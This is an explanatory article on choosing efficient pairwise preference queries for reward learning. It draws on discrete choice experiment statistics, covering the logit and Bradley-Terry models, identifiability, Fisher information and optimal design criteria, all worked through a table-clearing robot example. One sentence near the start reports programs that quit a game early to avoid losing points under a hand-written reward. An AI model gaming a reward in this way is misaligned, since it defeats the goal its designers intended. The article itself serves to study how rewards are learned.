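# Designing efficient preference queries with discrete choice experiment methods

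## What a choice between two options reveals about a reward function

A reward function assigns a number to behaviour, with higher numbers for behaviour that people want more. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, this function defines the program's goal. Engineers can write one by hand, but this is hard for many tasks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives a household robot and a car on a busy street as examples where it is unclear what a suitable reward function would be. It also lists hand-written rewards that went wrong, including one that led programs to quit a game early because they lost points by staying in it.

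A common alternative is to estimate the reward function from people's choices. A person picks the better of two pieces of behaviour, then does the same for other pairs until the function can be estimated closely enough. A question with two or more options and one pick is called a query, and the person who answers it is the respondent.

A respondent may need minutes to watch two clips or read two long texts, and then gives only one of two possible answers, so the choice of pairs matters a good deal. According to lecture slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, well-chosen comparisons could cut annotation costs by 80%, though for language models the gains should be largest when budgets are small and prompts are diverse. Statisticians in marketing and transport research have worked on choosing comparisons for decades, and machine-learning researchers have developed their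 own selection rules for much the same purpose. Both groups mostly start from the same model of how a person answers.

### Choice experiments and reward learning

Market researchers use conjoint analysis to find out how much each property of a product adds to its appeal. They show people whole products and infer the value of each property from their reactions. Early studies asked people to rank or rate the products, but discrete choice experiments, the version relevant here, only ask them to choose between products.

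Bliemer and Rose, in *Designing and Conducting Stated Choice Experiments*, give the example of two laptops that differ in processor, hard disk and price. Each of these properties is a feature, and the values it can take are its levels, such as $1,800 and $2,100 for price. In another of their queries, a doctor chooses between two treatments for a 70-year-old patient with advanced prostate cancer. One treatment has a 70% chance of a cure and a high risk of permanent side effects; the other has a 50% chance and a low risk. The doctor has to trade the chance of a cure against the risk of side effects, and the choice gives some information about the rate at which he trades them.

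In preference-based reinforcement learning, people answer the same kind of question about a program's behaviour. Two groups introduced it independently in 2011, according to Kaufmann and colleagues. The options are often trajectories, which are records of what a robot or a game-playing agent did from one moment to the next. The respondent does not need to be able to operate the robot well, which is an advantage over learning from demonstrations. For language models, the options are usually two responses to the same prompt, and developers use the choices to train a reward model, a neural network that predicts how much people value a response. The more recent name for this line of work is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

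The two literatures grew up with separate vocabularies for nearly the same objects.

| Term | Other names in choice research | Other names in reward learning |
|---|---|---|
| query | choice set, choice task | comparison, preference pair |
| respondent | agent, decision-maker | annotator, labeller |
| option | alternative | trajectory, response |
| feature | attribute, factor | embedding dimension |
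| weight | part-worth, preference parameter | reward parameter |
| systematic utility | representative utility | reward |

Choice researchers distinguish between labelled and unlabelled experiments. In a labelled experiment, the options have names such as "train" and "bus", the names themselves influence people's choices, and each option may need its own utility function. In an unlabelled experiment, with options such as "Laptop A" and "Laptop B", a single utility function covers all options. Reward learning fits the unlabelled case because the same reward function scores both the left and right clips.

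### From random utility to the logit model

People do not answer consistently. The same person may reverse a close call an hour later, and two people may disagree about it. Louis Thurstone, a psychologist, proposed in 1927 that an option has no fixed value in the mind at the moment of choice, only a value that varies around some average. Models built on this idea are random-utility models. They write the utility of option $i$ as

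$$U_i = V_i + \varepsilon_i ,$$

where $V_i$ is the systematic part, here the reward, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random. The respondent picks the option with the highest $U_i$. Because of the random part this is sometimes an option with a lower $V_i$, and that randomness in the answers is response error.

The random part of the model can be interpreted in different ways. According to the scientific background to Daniel McFadden's economics prize on the Nobel Prize (2018) website, psychologists treat choice itself as random, whereas McFadden assumes that each person chooses deterministically and the analyst lacks information. The two views can't be separated mathematically, because, as McFadden (1976) points out in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, one person who draws a new utility function for every question is formally equivalent to a crowd of people with fixed but different utility functions who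 each answer once. For language models, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, assume that people have fixed differences. Every response has a true score, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the randomness comes from which annotator gets the question. On this view, some of the apparent error is real disagreement between annotators.

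Calculating choice probabilities requires a distribution for $\varepsilon_i$. The usual assumption is that the random parts are independent and all follow the same Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* abbreviates this assumption to "i.i.d. Extreme Value". For the standard Gumbel distribution, the probability that $\varepsilon_i$ lies below $t$ is $F(t) = \exp(-e^{-t})$, and the density is $f(t) = e^{-t}\exp(-e^{-t})$.

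Option $i$ wins if $\varepsilon_j < V_i - V_j + \varepsilon_i$ for every other option $j$. Suppose for a moment that $\varepsilon_i$ equals $t$. By independence, the probability of beating all the others is then a product of terms $F(V_i - V_j + t)$, and averaging over $t$ gives

$$P_i = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} f(t) \prod_{j \neq i} \exp\!\left(-e^{-t}\, e^{V_j - V_i}\right) dt .$$

All the exponentials share the factor $e^{-t}$, so their exponents add up. With $S = \sum_j e^{V_j - V_i}$, where the sum now includes $i$ itself, the integrand is $e^{-t}\exp(-S e^{-t})$. Substituting $s = e^{-t}$ turns the integral into $\int_0^\infty e^{-Ss}\,ds = 1/S$, and therefore

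$$P_i = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}} .$$

This is the logit model. Machine-learning researchers know the formula as the softmax. With only two options, A and B, it reduces to

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_A - V_B)}} = \sigma(V_A - V_B),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that equals one half at zero. The two-option case is the Bradley-Terry model, and only the difference between the two utilities appears in it.

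Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect many reasons for using the Gumbel distribution besides the convenient integral. One, from 1967, supposes that an impression arises from a large number of small stimuli. If the impression is their average, it tends to a normal distribution, which gives the model Thurstone used. If it is the strongest of them, it tends for many kinds of stimuli to a Gumbel distribution, which gives Bradley-Terry. The two models usually fit data almost equally well, as Hamilton and colleagues note, so the choice between them matters little with two options. The independence assumption is more doubtful, particularly when a query contains three or more options and some are near-copies of each other.

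The mathematician Ernst Zermelo used the formula in 1928 to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In 1959, Duncan Luce derived the version for many options from the axiom that the relative odds of two options do not depend on which other options are available. Train (2003), in *Logit*, credits Anthony Marley with showing that Gumbel errors lead to the formula and McFadden with showing the converse, that the formula requires such errors. McFadden also made the model practical for analyzing data on real decisions, such as the choice between car and bus.

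### Weights, difference vectors and a small example

So far every option has its own utility. This works when there are few options and many comparisons. Sun and colleagues cite a public chatbot contest in which 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In data for a reward model, however, a given response typically appears in only one comparison, so $N$ responses come with $N/2$ answers. Estimating $N$ separate scores from random pairs takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ answers, and those scores would not help to score a new response.

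The way out is to describe options by features. Let $\phi(A)$ be the list of feature values of option A and write its reward as weights times features:

$$V_A = w \cdot \phi(A) = w_1\phi_1(A) + \dots + w_K\phi_K(A).$$

For a trajectory, $\phi$ may add up what happened over all its steps, such as the distance covered or the number of collisions. The unknowns are now the $K$ weights, however many options there are, and every answer about any pair bears on them. In a two-option query the utility difference becomes

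$$V_A - V_B = w \cdot (\phi(A) - \phi(B)) = w \cdot x .$$

Here $x$ is the difference vector, the features of A minus those of B. The respondent picks A with probability $\sigma(w \cdot x)$.

The running example is a robot that clears a table. Each trajectory has two features, fast (1 if the robot finishes within the time limit, otherwise 0) and careful (1 if it breaks nothing, otherwise 0). The respondent's weights are 1 for fast and 2 for careful. There are four kinds of trajectory and therefore six pairs. Each entry of a difference vector is −1, 0 or 1, and the six pairs produce only four distinct difference vectors if we ignore the order of the options.

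| Difference vector $x$ | Option A against option B | $w \cdot x$ | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | fast and careful against neither | 3 | 0.95 |
| (1, −1) | fast but careless against slow but careful | −1 | 0.27 |
| (1, 0) | fast against slow, equally careful | 1 | 0.73 |
| (0, 1) | careful against careless, equally fast | 2 | 0.88 |

Even when one option is better on both features, the respondent picks the worse option 5% of the time. In the query (1, −1), option A has the lower utility, but the respondent still picks it more than a quarter of the time. The vector (1, 0) describes two of the six pairs, the two careful runs and the two careless runs, because the runs in each pair differ only in speed. Under the model, the choice probabilities are the same for both pairs.

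Estimation runs this calculation in reverse. Let $y_n$ be 1 if the respondent picked option A in query $n$ and 0 if not. The log-likelihood of a candidate set of weights, meaning the logarithm of the probability of the observed answers if those weights were true, is

$$\ell(w) = \sum_n \big[\, y_n \log \sigma(w \cdot x_n) + (1 - y_n)\log(1 - \sigma(w \cdot x_n)) \,\big].$$

Maximum likelihood estimation searches for the $w$ that maximizes this expression, which is the same as in logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, with the difference vectors as inputs. The expression's slope is $\sum_n (y_n - \sigma(w \cdot x_n))\,x_n$, so each answer moves the weights along its difference vector, and the move is larger the less probable the answer was under the current weights. The function is concave, so an algorithm that climbs it cannot get stuck on a lower peak.

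Ordinary logistic regression adds a constant, called an intercept, to $w \cdot x$. We omit it here because it would imply a preference between two identical options. Without it, swapping the options turns $x$ into $-x$ and swaps their choice probabilities, since $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$. Real respondents do sometimes prefer one of two identical options. Bliemer and Rose mention a bias towards the option on the left among people who read from left to right, and they advise analysts to fit constants for it. Such a constant should be kept out of the reward because it describes the layout of the questionnaire.

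We can estimate the weights in the example by hand. Suppose the respondent answers the queries (1, 0) and (0, 1) a hundred times each and picks option A 73 and 88 times. The estimated weights are the log odds of picking A, $\log(73/27) = 0.99$ for fast and $\log(88/12) = 1.99$ for careful. We can also estimate the weights from the queries (1, 1) and (1, −1). If the respondent picks A 95 and 27 times out of a hundred, the log odds are 2.94 and −0.99. These estimate the sum and the difference of the weights, and solving for the weights gives 0.97 and 1.97. Finding which pair of queries gives estimates that vary less requires the Fisher information matrix.

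Maximum likelihood estimation can fail when there are very few answers. If some set of weights predicts every answer correctly, scaling those weights up always makes the answers more probable, so the likelihood has no finite maximum point. If the respondent sees each of the four queries once, there is a 0.45 probability that all four answers favour the option with the higher utility, and the estimate then has no finite value. For models with one score per option, Hamilton and colleagues give the condition that rules this out: however the options are split into two groups, someone must have preferred a member of the second group to a member of the first at least once. Analysts who work with few answers therefore usually add a prior distribution that treats very large weights as unlikely.

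Reward models for language models keep the same likelihood but replace $w \cdot \phi$ with the output of a neural network. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents this as the standard way to build a reward model, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the training as logistic regression on reward differences. The network learns the features, which makes them harder to inspect but does not change what a single comparison can reveal.

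### What choices cannot identify

Some facts about a reward function leave no trace in choices, however many answers one collects.

Adding 10 to the reward of every option leaves all the differences and choice probabilities unchanged. The ambiguity is greater for a language model because both responses in a query normally answer the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* contains a short proof that adding a different number for each prompt does not change the preference probabilities. A score of 3 for a poem and 1 for a piece of code therefore do not show that the poem is better. Economists face the same problem with a respondent's income, which is equal across all the options; the manual for the statistics program Stata explains that only relative differences among the utilities matter. Comparing responses to different prompts would remove part of the ambiguity, and Sun and colleagues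 see no inherent advantage in the usual restriction to a single prompt.

A missing constant doesn't affect which of several options is best, but it can matter for an agent that acts over time. Suppose respondents compare only ten-second clips. Adding a constant to the reward for every second doesn't change their answers, but it does affect an agent that can end its task early. The agent has a reason to stop early if it loses a point each second, and a reason to take longer than necessary if it gains one.

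Choices also do not determine the size of the weights. If the random parts of utility have scale $s$, so that $U_i = V_i + s\,\varepsilon_i$, the probability of choosing A is $\sigma(w \cdot x / s)$, which depends only on the ratio of $w$ to $s$. If the respondent in the example had twice as much random error ($s = 2$), the four probabilities in the table would be 0.82, 0.38, 0.62 and 0.73. A respondent with weights (0.5, 1) and the original amount of error would have the same probabilities. Analysts set $s$ to 1 by convention, so a large estimated weight may reflect either a strong preference or low random error.

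Ratios of weights don't depend on $s$, because it cancels, so care is worth twice as much as speed to this respondent whatever the value of $s$. When one of the features is a price, such ratios give the willingness to pay that many choice experiments are designed to measure. The ranking of options doesn't depend on $s$ either. The value of $s$ does matter when someone pools answers from people who differ in consistency, or adds the learned reward to another quantity with its own units, such as the energy that the robot uses.

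The designer of the queries controls the remaining limit. If a feature has the same value in both options of every query, its entry in every difference vector is zero and its weight drops out of the likelihood, so any value of that weight fits the answers equally well. In the example, a thousand answers to the query (1, 0) would give a very precise estimate of the weight on speed but no information about the weight on care. This can easily happen by accident in reward learning, where the options come from the program's current behavior. If the robot never breaks anything in the clips that people compare, the answers contain no evidence that breakage is bad, and a later version of the robot may well start breaking things. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the related point that, for language models, the source of the rejected responses determines which distinctions a reward model can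 learn.

If two features always change together, choices can't reveal their separate weights. Someone who asks only the query (1, 1) learns that the weights add up to about 3. The weight pairs (1, 2), (3, 0) and (−1, 4) all predict the same 95%, although a person with the last pair would prefer a slow robot. To identify $K$ weights, the queries must include $K$ difference vectors, none of which is a weighted sum of the others.

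## How to measure the information in a comparison

The designer of the table-clearing robot can collect two hundred answers by asking either the queries (1, 0) and (0, 1) or the queries (1, 1) and (1, −1), a hundred times each. Both plans identify the weights on speed and care, but they differ in how much the estimates would vary between repeated sets of answers. The designer can calculate this variation before asking any queries.

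### The Fisher information matrix

An estimate is more precise when the log-likelihood has a sharp peak, because weights slightly away from the best ones then make the observed answers much less probable. When the peak is flat, many different weights fit almost equally well.

For one answer, the slope of the log-likelihood is $(y - p)\,x$, where $p = \sigma(w \cdot x)$. Only $p$ changes with the weights, and the derivative of $\sigma$ is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, so the second derivative is $-p(1-p)\,xx^\top$. Here $xx^\top$ is the outer product of the difference vector with itself, a square table with $x_i x_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$. Independent answers add their contributions, and reversing the sign gives the Fisher information matrix:

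$$M(w) = \sum_n p_n(1-p_n)\, x_n x_n^\top .$$

The answer $y$ has dropped out of the formula, as Rose and Bliemer (2005), in *Constructing Efficient Choice Experiments*, note for the general logit model. A query therefore carries the same information whichever option the respondent picks, and the designer needs only the queries and a guess at the weights to compute it. (Rose and Bliemer leave the sign as it is, which is why their covariance formulas contain an extra minus.)

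The outer product determines which weights the answer gives information about. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of a yes-or-no answer. It is 0.25 when both answers are equally likely and falls towards zero as the answer becomes more predictable.

When there are many answers, the covariance matrix of the estimated weights is approximately the inverse $M^{-1}$. Its diagonal holds the variances of the estimates, and their square roots are the standard errors. For two weights the inverse is short enough to write out, as Toner, Grant-Muller and colleagues, in *Anything You Can Do, We Can Do Better*, do for transport surveys:

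$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat w_1) \approx \frac{\sum_n p_n(1-p_n)\,x_{n2}^2}{\det M}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat w_2) \approx \frac{\sum_n p_n(1-p_n)\,x_{n1}^2}{\det M}.$$

Suppose the designer knows nothing about the respondent and sets both weights to zero. Every $p$ is then one half, and one round of each plan gives

$$M_{(1,1),(1,-1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{(1,0),(0,1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

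The determinants are 0.25 and 0.0625. Each weight has a variance of 2 under the first plan and 4 under the second, so the second needs twice as many answers for the same precision. This is because every answer to (1, 1) or (1, −1) gives information about both weights, while an answer to (1, 0) gives none about the weight on care. Asking (1, 1) twice gives a matrix with 0.5 in all four entries. Its determinant is 0 and it has no inverse, because the two weights can't be estimated separately from those answers.

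The two pairs of queries perform more similarly at the respondent's true weights of 1 and 2, because the answer to (1, 1) is then 95% predictable and its factor $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.25 to 0.045. After a hundred answers to each query, the standard errors are 0.26 for both weights with (1, 1) and (1, −1). With (1, 0) and (0, 1), they are 0.23 for speed and 0.31 for care.

Standard errors can also be used to calculate sample sizes. An estimate differs significantly from zero at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors away. One round of (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives the weight on speed a standard error of 2.26, which shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so the designer needs $(1.96 \times 2.26 / 1)^2$, or about 20 rounds. The other plan needs 27. Rose and Scarpa (2007), in *Designs efficiency for non-market valuation with choice modelling*, present the general formula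 and warn that real surveys typically need more answers than the formula gives, because the model simplifies how people choose.

### Queries with more options, and rankings

In a query with $J$ options, the second derivative of the log-likelihood again doesn't depend on the answer. Let $P_j$ be the probability of choosing option $j$ and $\bar\phi = \sum_j P_j\,\phi_j$ the average feature vector under these probabilities. The information in the query is

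$$\sum_{j=1}^{J} P_j\,(\phi_j - \bar\phi)(\phi_j - \bar\phi)^\top ,$$

which is the covariance matrix of the features when one draws an option with its choice probability. With two options the deviations from the average are $(1-p)x$ and $-px$, and the sum reduces to $p(1-p)\,xx^\top$.

A two-option query can give information about only one direction in the space of weights, while a query with $J$ options can give information about up to $J-1$ directions. If the respondent sees all four kinds of trajectory and picks the best, the information matrix at zero weights has 0.25 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. That equals the average information per answer from alternating (1, 1) and (1, −1), so in this case the four-option query gives no more information per answer than well-chosen pairs.

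A full ranking gives more information than a single pick. The usual model for rankings is Plackett-Luce, which includes Bradley-Terry as a special case (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). It treats a ranking as a series of picks, first the best of all the options, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Each pick contributes its own covariance matrix. In the example, the three picks add 0.25, 0.22 and 0.17 to each diagonal entry on average. The total of 0.64 is about two and a half times the information of a single pick, though the respondent also has to do more work.

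One ranking of four options implies an answer for each of the six pairs, but these answers are not independent. Six separate comparisons would give diagonal entries of 1. An analyst who treats the six implied answers as separate comparisons therefore overstates the information by more than half.

### Four ways to score a design

A designer choosing the best set of queries has to compare matrices, and often neither of two matrices is better in every respect. At the true weights, for example, one plan estimated speed more precisely and the other estimated care more precisely. Statisticians therefore reduce each matrix to a single number, and the common methods are named by letters.

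The confidence region helps to picture them. It contains the weights reasonably compatible with the answers. For large samples, it is an ellipse around the estimate, or an ellipsoid when there are more than two weights.

| Criterion | Quantity to minimize | Geometric meaning |
|---|---|---|
| D | determinant of $M^{-1}$ | volume of the ellipsoid |
| A | trace of $M^{-1}$, the sum of the variances | sum of the squared half-axes |
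| G | largest $x^\top M^{-1} x$ over the queries of interest | widest extent of the ellipsoid, measured along their difference vectors |
| V | average $x^\top M^{-1} x$ over the queries of interest | average squared extent along those vectors |

Choice researchers mostly use D-optimality and usually report the D-error, which is the determinant of $M^{-1}$ raised to the power $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of weights. Doubling the number of answers halves the D-error, so the ratio of two designs' D-errors equals the ratio of the answers they need to reach the same D-error. At the true weights, the D-error is 5.3 for the plan with (1, 1) and (1, −1) and 7.0 for the other, so the first plan needs about a quarter fewer answers.

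Changing a feature's units, such as from metres to centimetres, multiplies every design's determinant by the same factor, so the ranking of designs by D-error stays the same. The ranking by the A-criterion can change, because the new units can make one variance dominate the sum. The A-criterion suits cases where the weights have comparable scales and the analyst wants to report each of them. Rose and Scarpa write that it is less widely accepted than the D-criterion, and its dependence on units may be one reason.

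However, an ellipsoid with a small volume can be very thin in one direction and still long in another, where the estimate is imprecise. The Stanford lecture slides also list the E-criterion, which shortens the longest axis by maximizing the smallest eigenvalue of $M$.

The G- and V-criteria concern the variance of predictions. For a query with difference vector $x$, the variance of the predicted utility difference is $x^\top M^{-1}x$. Rose and Scarpa credit Kessels and colleagues (2006) with proposing both criteria for choice experiments, where the aim is often to forecast what people will choose. V-optimality makes sense when the designer knows which options will come up later. If nobody knows, G-optimality is more cautious because it limits the worst-case prediction variance. A designer who cares about only one decision, or one ratio of weights, may want a narrower criterion than any of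 these.

### When D- and G-optimality coincide

Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that, under certain conditions, the D-optimal design for estimating weights is also the G-optimal design for making predictions. This equivalence also provides a quick test of whether a design is optimal.

The theorem needs a design that is a probability distribution over the available queries, for example 50% of answers on one query and 50% on another, with no requirement that the counts be whole numbers. It also needs a fixed information weight for each query, $\lambda(x) = p(1-p)$, so the designer must first settle on a guess for $w$. With $\xi(x)$ for the share of answers that goes to query $x$, the information per answer is $M = \sum_x \xi(x)\,\lambda(x)\,xx^\top$. By the theorem, a design maximizes $\det M$ exactly when it minimizes the largest value of

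$$d(x) = \lambda(x)\, x^\top M^{-1} x$$

over all available queries, and at the optimum this largest value equals $K$. At zero weights, $\lambda$ is the same for every query and $d(x)$ is proportional to the prediction variance. With unequal choice probabilities, the equivalence holds for the variance weighted by $\lambda$, so a design that minimizes the largest unweighted variance can differ from the D-optimal one.

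The theorem follows from the fact that moving a small share of the answers to query $x$ changes the logarithm of the determinant at the rate $d(x) - K$. The average of $d(x)$ over the design's own queries is always $K$. If some available query has a value above $K$, moving answers to it improves the design. If no available query does, no small change helps, and because the logarithm of the determinant is concave, no large change helps either.

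In the running example at zero weights, an even split between (1, 1) and (1, −1) gives $d = 2$ for each of those queries and $d = 1$ for (1, 0) and (0, 1). The largest value equals the number of weights, 2, so no other mixture of the four queries has a larger determinant. An even split between (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives $d = 4$ for both (1, 1) and (1, −1). Because 4 is greater than 2, this design is not optimal, and adding (1, 1) and (1, −1) would improve it.

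The Stanford slides give a similar expression for the value of adding one more whole query. If $M$ now stands for the total information so far, a query with difference vector $x$ raises the logarithm of the determinant by $\log(1 + p(1-p)\,x^\top M^{-1}x)$. The gain is larger when the current estimate is less certain and when the answer is harder to predict.

Real designs contain whole numbers of queries, so they can only approximate the optimal shares. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, measure how uneven a design is by its coherence, the largest value of $x^\top W^{-1}x / K$ over its queries, where $W$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over all the answers. The lowest possible coherence is 1. Their illustration uses the same two queries as the running example, apart from the order of the options. One answer to each query gives a coherence of 1, whereas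 one answer to the first and 99 to the second give 50. Their simulations use an algorithm that rounds the optimal shares and then exchanges queries one at a time. It keeps the coherence below 2 whenever there are at least as many queries as weights.

### Large differences and predictable answers

A larger feature difference increases $xx^\top$, but it usually makes the answer more predictable, which reduces $p(1-p)$. With a single weight $w$, we can find the best compromise exactly. Let $u = wx$ be the utility difference. The information about $w$ is then $p(1-p)\,x^2 = u^2p(1-p)/w^2$. Since $w$ is constant, the best query maximizes $u^2p(1-p)$.

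| Utility difference $u$ | Probability $p$ of choosing the better option | $p(1-p)$ | $u^2p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.235 | 0.059 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.420 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.076 | 0.439 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.407 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.166 |

Setting the derivative to zero gives $u(2p-1) = 2$, with the solution $u \approx 2.399$ and $p \approx 0.917$. The most informative comparison is therefore one where the respondent picks the better option about eleven times out of twelve. The answers resemble coin tosses whatever the weight is if the difference is much smaller, and are nearly all the same if it is much larger. The curve is fairly flat near its peak, so missing the best difference by half a unit loses less than 10% of the information.

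When Toner and colleagues derived these numbers, most designers of transport surveys looked for marginal choices because they believed these carried the most information. Gunn had concluded in 1981 that choice probabilities near 50% were undesirable, but that analysis had little influence. In a survey of motorists' parking choices, Toner and colleagues found that a design based on their calculation outperformed a standard one, even though their advance guess at the weights was closer to the estimates from the standard design. That is one application, and designers still have to guess the weights before they can aim for a probability of 0.92.

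Toner and colleagues also state that, in designs with several weights, the ratio of a weight to its standard error cannot exceed about $\sqrt{0.439\,n}$ after $n$ answers. They had no formal proof of this limit, but one follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The variance of $\hat w_k$ is at least $w_k^2/(w^\top M w)$, and $w^\top M w$ is the sum over the queries of $u^2p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.439 for each query. Under the logit model, therefore, no weight can be expected to reach significance at the 5% level with fewer than nine answers. Only one weight at a time can attain the limit, so a design that is ideal for one weight is worse for the others.

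### Ties and designs with several features

A choice probability of one half says little about a query until one knows how the tie came about. If the two options are identical, $x$ is zero and so is the information. Now suppose that speed and care come in degrees, and one trajectory is two units faster but one unit less careful than the other. With weights of 1 and 2 the utilities are again equal, but the matrix is

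$$0.25 \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 \\ -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the answers provide good evidence about the rate at which the respondent trades speed for care. A query with ten times these differences is still a tie and carries a hundred times the information, as long as the linear model holds over that range. This is why Toner and colleagues find no positive lower limit for the variance of a ratio of weights. Ties reveal nothing about the overall size of the weights relative to response error, however. If $u = 0$ in every query, $w^\top M w$ is zero and the matrix has no inverse.

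Utility balance is therefore a poor measure of efficiency on its own. Rose and Scarpa compute it as a percentage, but they use it to find queries where one option dominates the other. The Stanford slides recommend items with $p$ near 0.5, but they derive this rule for test questions, where difficulty changes the probability of a correct answer without multiplying the unknown ability. For comparisons, the rule holds only among queries with the same $x^\top M^{-1}x$.

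Kanninen (2002), in *Optimal Design for Multinomial Choice Experiments*, worked out D-optimal designs for several features by treating the feature levels as free to vary. Her solutions resemble standard designs, except that the designer uses one feature, such as price, to adjust the choice probabilities.

The best choice probability $p$ for two-option queries is the one that maximizes the determinant. If all the features except one have a limited range and take their extreme values in a balanced pattern, and the designer adjusts the remaining feature so that every query has a utility difference of $u$ or $-u$, the determinant is proportional to $u^2[p(1-p)]^K$. It is largest when $u(2p-1) = 2/K$. The optimum moves towards an even choice as $K$ grows, because the factor $p(1-p)$ appears once for each weight, while only one direction gets larger with $u$.

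| Number of weights $K$ | Best utility difference | Best probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

If the robot's speed can vary continuously while care remains a yes-or-no feature, the best pair of queries compares a careful trajectory with a careless one that is faster by 0.46 units in the first query and 3.54 units in the second. The respondent picks the careful trajectory 82% of the time in the first query and 18% in the second. This pair has a D-error of 2.2, compared with 5.3 for (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the designer needs fewer than half as many answers. The gain depends on producing trajectories with the right speeds and on a good guess at the weights.

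### From large samples to small ones

Everything so far relies on $M^{-1}$ as the covariance of the estimates, which is a large-sample result. As the number of answers grows, the distribution of the maximum likelihood estimate approaches a normal distribution around the true weights with this covariance. By the Cramér-Rao inequality, no unbiased estimator can have a smaller variance. A designer cannot use either result to determine whether two hundred answers are enough. Even with a good matrix, some set of weights may predict every answer, in which case no finite estimate exists.

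Li and Xu provide bounds for finite samples. The bounds apply to any fixed set of two-option queries that identifies the weights, however uneven the set, and to an estimator with no prior or other restriction. Once the number of answers $N$ exceeds a threshold, a unique finite estimate exists with high probability. The threshold grows with the coherence of the design, with $K^{3/2}$ and with the cube of $B$, where $\log B$ bounds the utility difference in any query.

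They also prove lower limits on the worst-case error of any estimator that correspond to the classical criteria. For large enough $N$, the squared error of the weights is at least of the order of $\operatorname{tr}(W^{-1})/N$, which is the A-criterion without the factors $p(1-p)$. The largest squared error in a predicted utility difference is at least of the order of the coherence times $K/N$, a counterpart of the G-criterion. Maximum likelihood reaches both limits, up to logarithmic factors and powers of $B$, but it may need more answers to do so than to produce a finite estimate. Its bias shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ and its random error only in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, so the bias can dominate in small samples. The number of answers sufficient to reach the limit for the weights grows at a rate between $K^{3/2}$ and $K^2$, depending on the design. With a hundred weights, these powers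 are 1,000 and 10,000.

The theorems don't specify their constants, so they can't be used to calculate a budget, but they give a reason to be wary of lopsided queries in small studies. At the supposedly ideal utility difference of 2.4, $B$ is 11 and $B^3$ is over 1,300, whereas $B^3$ is 20 at a difference of 1. The theorems' condition is only sufficient and may be far too pessimistic, but the 0.92 rule minimizes large-sample variance without accounting for whether a finite estimate exists.

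Li and Xu's results apply to queries fixed in advance. In reinforcement learning, the program usually picks new trajectories based on earlier answers, and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove a confidence region for that case. They restrict the weights to a ball of known radius so that the estimate is always finite. With high probability, the ellipsoids around the estimates contain the true weights in all rounds simultaneously. The shape of each ellipsoid comes from the sum of the $xx^\top$, again without $p(1-p)$, because a program can update this sum with little computation after each answer. Because the sum omits $p(1-p)$, the squared radius contains a factor $\kappa$, the largest value of $1/(p(1-p))$ over all the weights and difference vectors that the assumptions allow. This factor is 13 if utility differences can reach 2.4 and 150 if they can reach 5, even if the program never asks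 a query with a difference that large.

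## Designing a full set of queries in advance

In most choice surveys, the designer fixes all the queries before the first respondent answers one. Unlike in ordinary linear regression, the information in a query depends on the unknown weights that the survey is meant to estimate, because the weights determine the choice probabilities. Sándor and Wedel (2003), in *Differentiated Bayesian Conjoint Choice Designs*, call this "a circular problem". A designer can set the weights to zero, guess them, or average over many plausible values.

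This choice matters a lot in the example of the table-clearing robot. The table gives the determinant of the information matrix for one round of two plans, under three assumptions about the weights on speed and care.

| True weights | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (1, −1) and (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2500 | 0.0625 |
| (1, 2) | 0.0355 | 0.0387 |
| (2, 4) | 0.0010 | 0.0110 |

The D-efficiency of one plan relative to another is the inverse ratio of their D-errors. With two weights, this is the square root of the ratio of the determinants. At zero weights, the plan on the right has a D-efficiency of 50%, so it needs twice as many answers as the plan on the left. At weights of 1 and 2, the plans are almost equally good. At weights of 2 and 4, the plan on the left has a D-efficiency of 31% and needs more than three times as many answers as the plan on the right.

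A respondent with weights of 2 and 4 has the same tastes as one with weights of 1 and 2, but half the response error. This respondent chooses the fast and careful trajectory over the slow and careless one 99.8% of the time. Half the questions in the plan on the left make this comparison, so their answers give the designer almost no information.

### Assuming that all weights are zero

If the designer assumes all weights are zero, $p(1-p)$ is the same for every two-option query, so choosing the queries no longer requires knowing the weights they are meant to estimate. The designer can then use methods for designing linear experiments to produce a prior-free design.

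Designers of discrete choice experiments follow some old rules. Orthogonality means the features vary independently across the design. Level balance means each level of a feature appears equally often. Minimal overlap means the options within a query share as few levels as possible, so two options should differ in every feature.

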